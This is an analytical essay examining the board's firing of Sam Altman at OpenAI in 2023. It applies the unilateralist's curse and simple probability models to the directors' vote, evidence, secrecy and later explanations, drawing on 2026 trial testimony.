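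Repeated votes raise the risk of a wrongful removal, but too little to explain much. Suppose the same four directors had voted every month for a year, with new, independent errors each time. The chance of at least one wrongful removal would rise from 0.06% to about 0.8%. They would need almost 1,100 votes before a wrongful removal became more likely than not. Real directors do not form a new opinion from scratch each month, so repeated votes would add even less risk.

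A more serious concern is that Sutskever was waiting for the board's membership to change. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all been as loyal to Altman as Brockman was, five votes for removal would have been impossible on the old board, however strong the evidence. That fits Sutskever's testimony that "planning" was the wrong word, because removal "didn't seem feasible". But if the three had been open-minded, removal would have been easier before they left than after, as the table shows. How much his wait matters therefore depends on how those three would have voted, and Sutskever's impression that the old majority was friendly to Altman is weak evidence of that.

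Bostrom and colleagues note that some people may be unable to undertake an initiative only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote that leaves them out will lean towards those in favour. No one has shown that Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board because they opposed firing Altman, but if they were friendlier to him than the directors who stayed, their absence biased the vote in the same way. The four directors who voted to fire him were a majority of the six on the board in November, but they might have been outvoted in January, when those three were still members.

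Even so, it is hard to call Sutskever a unilateralist. For a year he thought Altman should perhaps go, but he believed that most of the board would disagree and did not press for removal. Someone following the paper's advice to imagine a vote would have done the same. He also did not arrange the directors' departures. His conduct would look worse if he had repeatedly proposed removal or pushed out directors who opposed it, but he testified to neither.

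### Who could set the process going

A different argument concerns the step before the vote. No individual could fire Altman, but any senior insider could take a complaint to the directors. Field reports that, by some accounts, Mira Murati more or less started the internal conversation about Altman and gave Sutskever much of the material for his memo. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

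The number of insiders matters here, because if 20 of them judge independently, it is 97% likely that at least one will wrongly conclude that an adequate chief executive should go. A company with many executives will therefore produce some mistaken complaints, even if every executive is honest. The danger depends on how the directors respond. If each director assesses a complaint separately, four of them must still be convinced, and the chance of a wrongful removal stays tiny. If the directors simply adopt the complainant's view, the most alarmed insider in effect makes the decision, even though the board votes.

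Sutskever's account puts the directors somewhere between those extremes. He told the independent directors about his concerns, and they asked him for screenshots to support what he said. They therefore did not act on his word alone, but they had the accuser assemble the evidence. Complaining to a board is not in itself a unilateral act, just as passing a promising drug on for further tests is not, but both become risky when the checks that follow are weak.

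### Authority and consent

People who defend the firing as a proper board decision and people who call it unilateral are often answering different questions. An action is authorised if the rules give someone the power to take it. It is unilateral if that person or small group can take it whatever the others think. An action can be both, as a veto in the UN Security Council is. The OpenAI employees who signed the letter against the board had no authority over who ran the company, but their action was not unilateral because more than 700 of them acted together.

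The directors who fired Altman acted collectively and had the authority to do so. The word "unilateral" fits better if the relevant group also includes the people whose work and money the company needed. Investors could refuse future funding, subject to the terms of their deals, and Microsoft could withhold its computing power. Karen Brenner, the specialist in law and business, told Fortune that investors "have a lot to say because they provide the capital". The four directors could start the removal on their own, but they needed the support of these people to make it last.

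This wider group does not fit the original model, though, because neither Microsoft nor the employees could dismiss Altman. They could only resist or reverse the dismissal. Their number therefore made the firing more likely to fail, whether or not it was right, but did not make a wrongful firing more likely.

Murati's position shows that the board's authority did not secure consent. The directors could appoint her interim chief executive with their signatures, but they also needed her to defend the firing to the staff. According to Toner's testimony, which Field reports, Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati had a pivotal part in legitimising the firing, by telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had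 been a significant factor in it.

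## What the directors knew and how independent their judgements were

The four-vote requirement strongly protected against a wrongful removal only if the directors judged Altman independently. The independence of their judgements depended on what they knew, how they had learned it and how much of it they had checked.

### The allegations and Altman's answers

Toner gave the first detailed account of the directors' reasons on 28 May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had made the board's job difficult for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and, in some cases, lying outright. She described several incidents and said there were others she could not share.

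Toner said that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, report that she repeated this in her deposition. She said it had not surprised her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she may favour his side, but she and Toner agree that the board was not told beforehand.

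Altman may have thought the launch of ChatGPT too minor to mention to the board, because OpenAI had presented it as a research preview and developers could already use the family of models behind it. If so, his silence was an honest misjudgement of what a board needs to hear. But Toner took it as a sign that he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Toner also said that Altman constantly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, but had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, puts the fund at $175 million and says that OpenAI's investors would not have shared in its profits. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. Toner's and Altman's statements could both be true, because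 a person can legally own a fund without taking its profits. The directors still needed to know about it, because they could not apply the board's conflict-of-interest rule to interests they had not heard about. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, but in May 2026 he confirmed in court that he had an indirect one through Y Combinator, Bloomberg reported.

Several allegations concerned safety reviews. Toner said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. Hagey gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was then preparing. Toner later learned that the committee had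 approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about a GPT-4 trial that Microsoft ran in India without the committee's approval. This is weaker evidence against him, since Microsoft ran the trial and the complaint is only that he did not mention it.

Murati supplied the best evidence of a specific false statement. In Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, she recalls Altman telling her that OpenAI's lawyers had excused a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the internal body that examined models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer at the company, and sent the model to the DSB anyway. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lead lawyer contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4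 Turbo without a safety review. If Murati was talking about the same model, as seems likely, her testimony supports the charge that Altman said something untrue but contradicts the claim that the model skipped its review. Altman also made the statement to Murati, an employee, whereas OpenAI's announcement accused him of a lack of candour with the board.

Toner also alleged that Altman began lying to other directors to push her off the board after she published a research paper in October 2023 that seemed to criticise OpenAI and favour its rival Anthropic. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him by then, so the quarrel over the paper did not start the process. Altman had a reasonable complaint about the paper. Sutskever, who voted with Toner a few weeks later, testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. But the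 allegation that Altman lied to directors about one another is probably the most serious, if true, because a chief executive who can do that can influence who oversees him.

The last group of complaints came from inside the company. Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told the directors about a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", and said that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. They thought he would not change, and they sent screenshots. Toner did not name them, but later testimony leaves little doubt that they were Sutskever and Murati. McCauley testified about "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour. She also described what Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, calls a "toxic culture of lying", in which other people had begun to copy him.

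Altman answered under oath on 12 May 2026, mostly in general terms. He rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). His lawyers later complained in a brief that the cross-examination had been "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" (Tech Brew).

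Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident, but said that after years of such explanations the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". It is sensible to judge someone's reliability on the whole pattern, since a run of unlikely excuses is much less believable than any one of them. But directors who have stopped trusting a chief executive will tend to read the next ambiguous incident as another lie, and then count it as further evidence against him.

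### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever told the independent directors about his concerns before he wrote anything down. One or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a long memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives, and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he wanted the directors to know about this and that he thought they should dismiss Altman.

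Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had prepared the memo because the directors asked for it. On that account, he reached his conclusion first and assembled the supporting documents afterwards, although Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives the impression of a longer investigation. This order does not make the documents misleading, but someone who already favours dismissal is likely to collect material that supports it.

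Press accounts differ on the memo's length. At the deposition, Musk's lawyer said it was 52 pages long and Sutskever agreed. The page numbers are consistent with that, since the second page was numbered 529 and lawyers cited pages as late as 570. Sutskever also sent the directors a similar memo criticising Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not obtained by then. Higher totals in the press probably count both memos.

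Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" about what he included and wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had "fully believed" what she told him and had not checked her claims with the other people involved. The memo had a section on what Altman had told Murati about Kwon and the DSB, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon or to the human resources executive who, according to the memo, had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati. A claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer also came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not asked Brockman about it, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

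Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, where Altman worked previously, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, so the claim had passed through at least three people before the directors read it. It is also disputed. Toner said in 2024 that reporting since OpenAI fired Altman had shown that Y Combinator had fired him too. Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, denies this and says the firm asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay.

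The memo suggested that the directors speak to certain people, including Bob McGrew, a senior research manager. Sutskever did not know whether they had done so and could not recall discussing it with them. According to Toner, the directors discussed the complaints intensively for several weeks but told almost nobody outside their legal team. They could hardly have interviewed many witnesses without Altman finding out, so their secrecy limited what they could check.

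In his deposition, Sutskever conceded that he had not known whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and he now thought that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had learned any facts that changed his view, he said no. At the trial in May 2026 he again confirmed that he had written of a pattern of lying.

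### Murati as a source

Murati spoke to the independent directors herself, and Sutskever also passed on to them what she had told him and the screenshots she had given him. A director who heard the same complaint from both might easily have mistaken it for two independent pieces of evidence.

Agreement between two witnesses can be much stronger evidence if they judged independently. Suppose an allegation is as likely to be true as false, and each witness judges such matters correctly 80% of the time. If one witness supports the allegation, the odds that it is true become 4 to 1. If a second witness judges independently and agrees, the odds become 16 to 1. If the second is only repeating the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, even if both are sincere.

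Not everything from Murati was hearsay, however. She had seen first-hand how Altman treated her, and a genuine screenshot does not depend on the honesty of the person who supplies it. She could show the directors messages in which Altman contradicted himself, but she chose which ones to show, and the directors had no way of knowing how many ordinary exchanges she had left out or what the other people in the conversations would have said about the messages.

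It is also unclear what Murati wanted the directors to do. According to Toner, the two executives said that Altman was the wrong leader and would not change. Khaleej Times reported Murati's testimony that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Peters quotes her calling her criticism "completely management related". Toner had already said in 2024 that the executives had since tried to minimise what they told the board.

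On the Sunday night, two days after the firing, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", and that she hoped Satya Nadella would help to undo the decision, according to The Verge (2026). Her texts show what she wanted when the company seemed close to collapse, but not what she had said in October. Both women may be telling the truth as they remember it. People often complain bitterly about a boss without expecting anyone to dismiss him, and the directors may have wrongly taken the strength of Murati's complaints as support for removing Altman.

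### Safety or candour

The directors consistently cited Altman's lack of candour, rather than safety, when they explained why they fired him. Many people assumed that safety was the reason because OpenAI's mission was to develop AGI safely. The directors' announcement said that Altman had not been candid with them. In her deposition, Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

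Others who looked into the decision reported the same thing. Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed interim chief executive that Sunday, wrote on X that he had asked about their reasoning before taking the job and that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had an interest in reassuring employees and customers that OpenAI would keep selling its models, but he also had direct access to the directors. OpenAI's summary of the later WilmerHale review attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety.

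The strongest public support for the safety explanation was a Reuters report, published on 22 November 2023, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the directors before the firing. The researchers warned of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Some people at the company connected the discovery with Q*, a project whose model could solve school-level mathematics problems. The reporters had not seen the letter, and their sources described it as one item in a longer list of grievances. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

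Nobody has produced good evidence that the Q* research prompted the directors to act. Toner did not mention it when she explained the decision in 2024, and Sutskever's memo was about how Altman treated people. The project was real, and OpenAI continued it under the name Strawberry. In September 2024 the company released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering.

Still, the directors' concerns about safety and candour overlapped. Some of the statements they thought were false were about safety reviews, and a board that cannot rely on such statements cannot supervise safety. McCauley testified that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". According to Reuters, Sutskever told the court that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. According to Farrow and Marantz's investigation, as quoted by Semafor, some directors concluded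 from the memos that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" but that he "could not be trusted". The directors' immediate reason for firing Altman was distrust, and their beliefs about AI made it seem much more urgent than it would have at an ordinary company.

Directors are unusually well placed to judge whether a chief executive has been giving them accurate information, because they know what he told them. Their judgement would probably have been less reliable on whether a new model was dangerous, which is a hard technical question, and three of the four directors did not do AI research at OpenAI.

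### What shared evidence does to the vote

The effect of shared evidence can be added to the earlier model of the vote. As before, suppose that removing Altman was a mistake (V* = −1), that a director wrongly favours removal with a probability p of about 0.16, and that all four had to agree. Now suppose that with probability c the four share a single judgement, because they rely on the same source or make the same assumption. Otherwise they judge independently. The chance of a wrongful removal is then

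P = c·p + (1 − c)·p⁴

The first term covers the case in which one mistake misleads everyone, and the second covers the case in which four people must make separate mistakes. The table also gives the chance that a justified removal (V* = +1) fails, and the odds that a unanimous vote for removal is right if removal was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand.

| Chance that the four share one judgement (c) | Wrong removal goes ahead | Right removal fails | Odds that a unanimous vote is right |
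|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 50% | 790 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 46% | 33 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 33% | 8 to 1 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 5 to 1 |

Even slight dependence between the directors' judgements removes most of the protection that comes from needing four of them to agree. If the chance that they share a judgement (c) is only one in ten, a wrongful removal is about 26 times as likely as when they are fully independent. At c = 0.5, nearly all of the risk comes from shared mistakes rather than four separate ones.

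Sharing a judgement also makes four directors less likely to miss a justified removal, which is otherwise very likely when they must be unanimous. If wrongly removing a CEO and wrongly keeping one are equally bad, and the occasions for each mistake are equally common, four directors who always agree make the wrong decision 16% of the time, while four independent ones do so about 25% of the time. Dependence therefore did not necessarily make the board's decisions worse overall, though it made the directors' unanimity much weaker evidence that they were right.

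Why the directors agreed also matters. If four directors each start with an independent estimate, share their estimates and act on the average, they will vote unanimously. The average is typically half as far from the truth as a single estimate, so the chance of a wrongful removal falls from 16% to about 2%, and so does the chance of missing a justified one. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberation. Four directors who are all convinced by one person's memo will also vote unanimously, but with no more information than that person had.

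One-sided evidence can raise the chance that a shared judgement is wrong above 16%. If a memo raises every director's estimate of the value of removing Altman by half a standard deviation, the chance rises to 31%, and if it raises them by a full standard deviation, to 50%. Discussion among the directors would not correct this, because they would all start from estimates that were too high. A reply from Altman or interviews with the people named in the memo might have corrected it.

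None of these risks is the unilateralist's curse, in which one person's overestimate is enough to decide the outcome. A majority vote can correct one person's error, but not an error that most voters share. If the four directors were wrong about Altman because they all believed Murati, they erred more like one badly informed person than like an outlier in a well-informed group.

### How independent the four directors were

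No one can measure c for a real board, but the evidence suggests that it was well above 0 and below 1. Toner had learned for herself about the GPT-4 approvals. McCauley had watched Altman's dealings with the board for five years. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he considered lying. D'Angelo's reasons are the least well documented of the four, but he asked for screenshots, which suggests that he did not simply accept what Sutskever said.

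The four directors also disagreed about other matters, which makes it less likely that they agreed about Altman merely out of loyalty to one another. Sutskever did not have much contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and at one point that autumn he had supported removing Toner. When the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after the firing, he was "very unhappy" about it, while the others were much more supportive.

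Money does not explain Sutskever's vote either. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that he owned about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the directors fired Altman. Damage to the company would have made those shares worth less. The independent directors held no shares. All four therefore seem to have meant well, as the model of the curse assumes, but good intentions do not make people's evidence independent.

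The case for a higher c rests mainly on the timing. Toner said the directors had been trying to improve the board's procedures, and that the executives' complaints, which mostly came in October, were "a huge deal". In her deposition she described Sutskever's approach as the starting point for the decision. So the directors had separate reasons to distrust Altman, but the evidence that persuaded them to fire him probably came largely from two people, one of whom had got most of his documents from the other.

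### What outsiders could not see

The directors may have known far more than their critics did, even if their evidence was poor by a court's standards. Altman might have given an employee one version of a decision and an investor another. The directors could compare what he had told them with what his senior executives said in private and had reasons not to repeat in public. Toner said that people at the company were very afraid of going against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. If she was right, the lack of open complaints before the firing was weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

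Testimony in 2026 supported part of what the directors believed. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that a lawyer asked Murati whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by autumn 2023. "Not always," she replied. She also agreed that he had undermined her and had set executives against one another, two of the main charges in Sutskever's memo. Murati was the source of much of that memo, so her testimony is not independent confirmation, but it shows that Sutskever had not invented or badly distorted her complaints. Her testimony is more credible because she gave it under oath and was admitting that she had distrusted a man whose return she had publicly supported.

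Even so, the truth of the allegations is not enough to show that the directors should have fired Altman. In the model, V* is the value of removing him, which depends on the consequences as well as on his conduct. The directors had to judge whether a successor would do better, and whether the employees and Microsoft would accept one. They had inside information about Altman's honesty but knew much less about these questions, and they could not learn more without telling people what they were planning. They may have had no independent judgements about how the employees would react. Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at the company, and he had not foreseen a strong reaction.

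## Secrecy before the firing and silence after it

Critics of the firing often treat two complaints as one, that the directors consulted almost nobody before they acted and that they gave almost no reasons afterwards. The failure to consult matters more for the unilateralist's curse, because people who pool their judgements in advance can catch one another's mistakes. An explanation afterwards comes too late to prevent a mistaken decision, but it can still win over people whose cooperation the directors need, and their reaction may expose a mistake while there is time to undo it.

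### Who knew before the announcement

Sutskever started the discussions. Robertson and Lopatto report Toner's testimony that he approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which summarises Keach Hagey's reporting, describes a more guarded phone call, in which Sutskever withheld his own view and suggested that Toner talk to Murati. For the next few weeks, the four directors, their lawyers and Murati kept the subject among themselves.

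Murati knew more than anyone else outside the board, but the directors went to her for information rather than advice. They told her on the evening of Thursday 16 November that they had decided to fire Altman, and she promised to keep quiet. According to an account published that December, they took her promise to mean that she supported the firing, or at least would not fight it, and they assumed that other employees would go along with it.

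Everyone else found out on Friday 17 November.

| Who | When they learned of the firing |
|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Thursday evening |
| Sam Altman | Friday, about noon |
| Microsoft | Friday, between one and twenty minutes before the announcement |
| Greg Brockman | Friday, soon after 12:20 p.m., as the announcement appeared |
| Other executives, staff and investors | From the announcement or later |

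Altman joined the video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, expecting to meet Sutskever alone. He found the three independent directors there as well, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Sutskever read a brief statement. Microsoft had one minute's notice, according to Fortune, citing Axios, while in another account an OpenAI executive called Satya Nadella about twenty minutes beforehand. Neither would have given Nadella time to influence the decision. Brockman wrote on X that evening that he had learned the news from Sutskever on a separate call, and that the managers other than Murati had found out shortly afterwards.

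The directors therefore never asked Brockman, the other executives, the staff or the investors what they thought. They also do not seem to have asked the three people who had left the board that year, although all three had seen how Altman dealt with a board. One of them, Shivon Zilis, texted Altman after the firing that she had "no idea what's going on". Another, Reid Hoffman, began calling people to find out whether Altman had committed some clear offence, and found nothing. Consulting either of them would have been risky, since Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and Zilis worked for one of Elon Musk's companies.

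### Why the directors kept it from Altman

Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that he had worried it would leak, which he called "a generalized concern". Some of the pages were photographs taken with a phone, apparently to avoid leaving a trace on company devices. A director who received them remembered him as terrified. The independent directors shared his fear of what Altman would do. A person familiar with their discussions said it was clear that Altman would do anything he could to undermine the board as soon as he found out.

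The directors had some grounds for this, because Altman had already tried twice that year to have a director removed. The first was Adam D'Angelo. According to Toner's deposition, extracts of which appear in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold Poe, a product that ran on language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable only when someone was closely involved with a company training its own rival models, which Quora was not doing.

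When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo was causing confusion inside the company by being both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed him. She later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it and had complained to D'Angelo only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. This is Toner's account of a quarrel in which she took a side, and a director who is also a customer can cause real difficulties. Still, the change of reasons would have made most colleagues suspicious.

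The second attempt followed an October 2023 paper by Toner and two co-authors on how governments and companies signal their intentions on AI. Altman confronted Toner because the paper appeared to criticise OpenAI for stoking hype. She defended the paper but later apologised to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it.

Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, says Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave. McCauley had not said this, and in her deposition she agreed that the misrepresentation was one of the reasons for the firing. A person familiar with Altman's side said he admits he was "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denies trying to manipulate the board.

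The directors discovered the discrepancy by comparing notes, which is a small example of the benefit of pooling information. The discrepancy also shows why they wanted to talk without Altman. Sutskever seldom spoke to Toner or McCauley, so he depended on others to tell him what they thought. A chief executive who relays opinions between directors can distort them, and the directors then pool views that nobody holds. This was a good reason to keep Altman out of the discussions, but it had no bearing on whether to consult anyone else.

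The directors kept other people out because of the risk of a leak. Anyone they consulted could have decided that Altman deserved a warning, so each consultation would have created another small unilateralist situation. If each person had a 5% chance of telling Altman, the chance of a leak would be 23% after consulting five people and 64% after twenty. The risk would also have grown with each day of delay, which helps explain the haste.

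### The alternatives

The directors could have warned Altman that he would lose his job unless he changed. A warning might have corrected a misunderstanding, such as Altman not realising how much the directors expected him to tell them. But informal warnings had not achieved much. According to Field, Murati gave Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, Altman at one point responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she said she would not share the criticism with the board.

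People on a tense call after the firing remember the directors pressing Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and Altman replying that he could not change his personality. Altman does not recall the exchange and says he may have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. A formal warning from the whole board would have carried more weight than a complaint from a subordinate. But it would have revealed to Altman what the directors were considering while he still had two votes and a plan to remove one of them. It would also have done little to test the evidence, because most of the alleged lies were in the past.

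An outside inquiry would have tested the evidence much better. Investigators could have asked Jason Kwon what he had told Altman about safety reviews, and asked Brad Lightcap about the story of Altman's departure from Y Combinator. But they would have been questioning people who still reported to Altman. Some employees who spoke to WilmerHale after his return were uneasy about sharing their concerns because they doubted the lawyers would protect their anonymity, and an inquiry before the firing would have faced the same difficulty.

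The directors could have reduced this difficulty by putting Altman on leave. The four who fired him could presumably also have removed him from the board and suspended him during an investigation. He could not then have outvoted them or supervised the witnesses, and he would have had a chance to respond. The staff might still have revolted, since Altman could have contacted the same allies. But a suspension is easier to reverse than a dismissal, and without presenting evidence, the board could have defended a decision to investigate more easily than a finding that he had misled them. Of all the alternatives, leave would have corrected the most errors while giving Altman the least warning.

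The board had already tried to appoint new directors before firing Altman. Heath reports that it considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, four researchers concerned with AI safety. Toner testified that Altman stalled and contributed significantly to the deadlock, generally proposing people from commercial start-ups instead. Her testimony supports Gwern's guess that the seats were empty because of a stalemate. McCauley said that the failure to add independent members, including an expert on AI safety, had "exacerbated our concerns".

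New directors would have brought fresh judgement, and the others could have sought them without telling Altman why, although suddenly electing them over his objections would have alerted him anyway. The choice of people also mattered, because four researchers who all worried about AI risk might have shared many of Toner's assumptions, and Altman's candidates might have shared his. The people Altman favoured included Bret Taylor, who later chaired the new board. McCauley remembered that Taylor had told D'Angelo he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him.

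Sounding out the executives would have helped the directors most in predicting how the company would react, which was what they understood least. Asking Kwon or Lightcap would have meant asking them to deceive their boss, and one of them might well have refused. But Murati already knew, so the directors could have asked her on Thursday night without telling anyone new. She was to be interim chief executive, and they needed to find out whether she would defend the firing in front of her colleagues, what she would need to do so, and how many people might leave. It seems that they inferred her answers from her promise to keep quiet. Reece (2025) quotes Hagey's judgement that the directors "had banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a permanent chief executive.

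The directors seem to have deliberately kept their plan from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, because they thought he would warn Altman. That fear was reasonable, since the two had worked closely for more than four years. But after the firing, Nadella first tried to stabilise OpenAI under Murati while he found out why the directors had acted and whether they might reconsider. Microsoft publicly affirmed its commitment to her and her team. Nadella might have opposed the firing even after a full briefing, but the directors could have given him one as soon as Altman knew, when he could no longer tip Altman off.

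### What they told people afterwards

In their announcement, the directors wrote that the firing followed "a deliberative review process". They said Altman's lack of candour had been "hindering [the board's] ability to exercise its responsibilities", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, and expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati. They gave no example of what Altman had said or concealed, so readers could take the accusation to mean anything from a quarrel to a crime.

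Sutskever's later testimony that the process was rushed also seems to conflict with the word "deliberative". Both descriptions may be fair, since the directors had talked intensively for weeks, but mostly to one another.

Nadella called D'Angelo that Friday and asked whether Altman had done anything improper. D'Angelo said no and repeated the wording of the announcement. The Information reported at the time that an employee at an all-staff meeting that afternoon asked Sutskever whether the firing was a coup. He disagreed with the word and said the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission, but conceded that something about removing people this way was not ideal.

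On Saturday Lightcap sent the whole company a memo saying he had learned that the decision was "not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. The memo considerably weakened the directors' case, because it ruled out the explanations that would have made a sudden dismissal seem necessary and left one that sounded as if mediation could resolve it. It is also hard to reconcile with the directors' later sworn testimony, in which several of their complaints were about false or missing information on safety reviews. Either Lightcap had not heard those complaints, or he distinguished the company's practices from what Altman had told people about them.

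The directors repeatedly refused the executives' requests for examples and would not even mention Altman's attempt to remove Toner. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday Murati was among the executives pressing for Altman's reinstatement. That day the directors issued another statement, calling their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The statement was firmer than Friday's announcement but no more specific. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement. On Monday evening Nadella was still saying in public that he did not know what Altman had done, according to Fortune (2023). He said, "This idea that changes happen without being in the loop is not good."

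A remark Toner made in these meetings did more damage than any of the statements. Sutskever testified that the executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

In Toner's own version, reported by Fortune (2023), a company lawyer had told her that the firing might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. Sutskever did not mention this pressure. Toner answered that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission", a remark the employees' letter later attributed to the directors as a group. The versions differ on how definite she was and what prompted her, but nobody disputes that she said something of the kind.

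The remark is defensible as a reading of OpenAI's charter. The directors' primary duty was to humanity, so the lawyer was wrong to treat the company's survival as settling the question, and one can imagine an AI company that the world would be better off without. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but for OpenAI in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. So the directors disagreed about how much the company's collapse would matter, and they apparently had not settled this before they acted, although the value of removing Altman depended largely on it.

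The executives had just given the directors important new information about the damage the firing was likely to do. Toner's answer gave the executives the impression that no amount of damage would change the directors' minds. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The directors kept negotiating, which shows they did care to some extent, but by then few people at the company believed that.

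### Why they said so little

The directors and people close to them have offered several explanations for the silence. Legal advice is the simplest. The directors reportedly followed it in drafting the announcement, and two people familiar with their thinking said that confidentiality bound them afterwards. No one has published the advice, so outsiders cannot tell how restrictive it was. Lawyers commonly warn clients against accusing someone of lying in public, and Altman himself worried about "crazy lawsuits" that weekend. But legal advice explains the wording of a press release better than it explains why D'Angelo told Nadella nothing in private. By Sunday night, two days too late, the directors had also given Murati all their reasons, so they evidently could explain themselves in confidence.

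Another explanation is that the directors were protecting Murati. In the passage Reece quotes, Hagey writes that they felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from her. This explanation has better support, because much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati and, by Toner's account, people at OpenAI were very afraid of retaliation. The directors were also relying on Murati to hold the company together, which would have been difficult if her colleagues had known about her part in the firing.

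Mowshowitz thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, but points out that the directors' wish to protect Murati cannot explain why they did not give her their reasons. It also cannot explain why they withheld evidence that had nothing to do with her. McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the firing, and only one, Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers, clearly depended on Murati. The directors knew about most of the others from their own dealings with Altman, and could have described two or three on Friday without exposing anyone.

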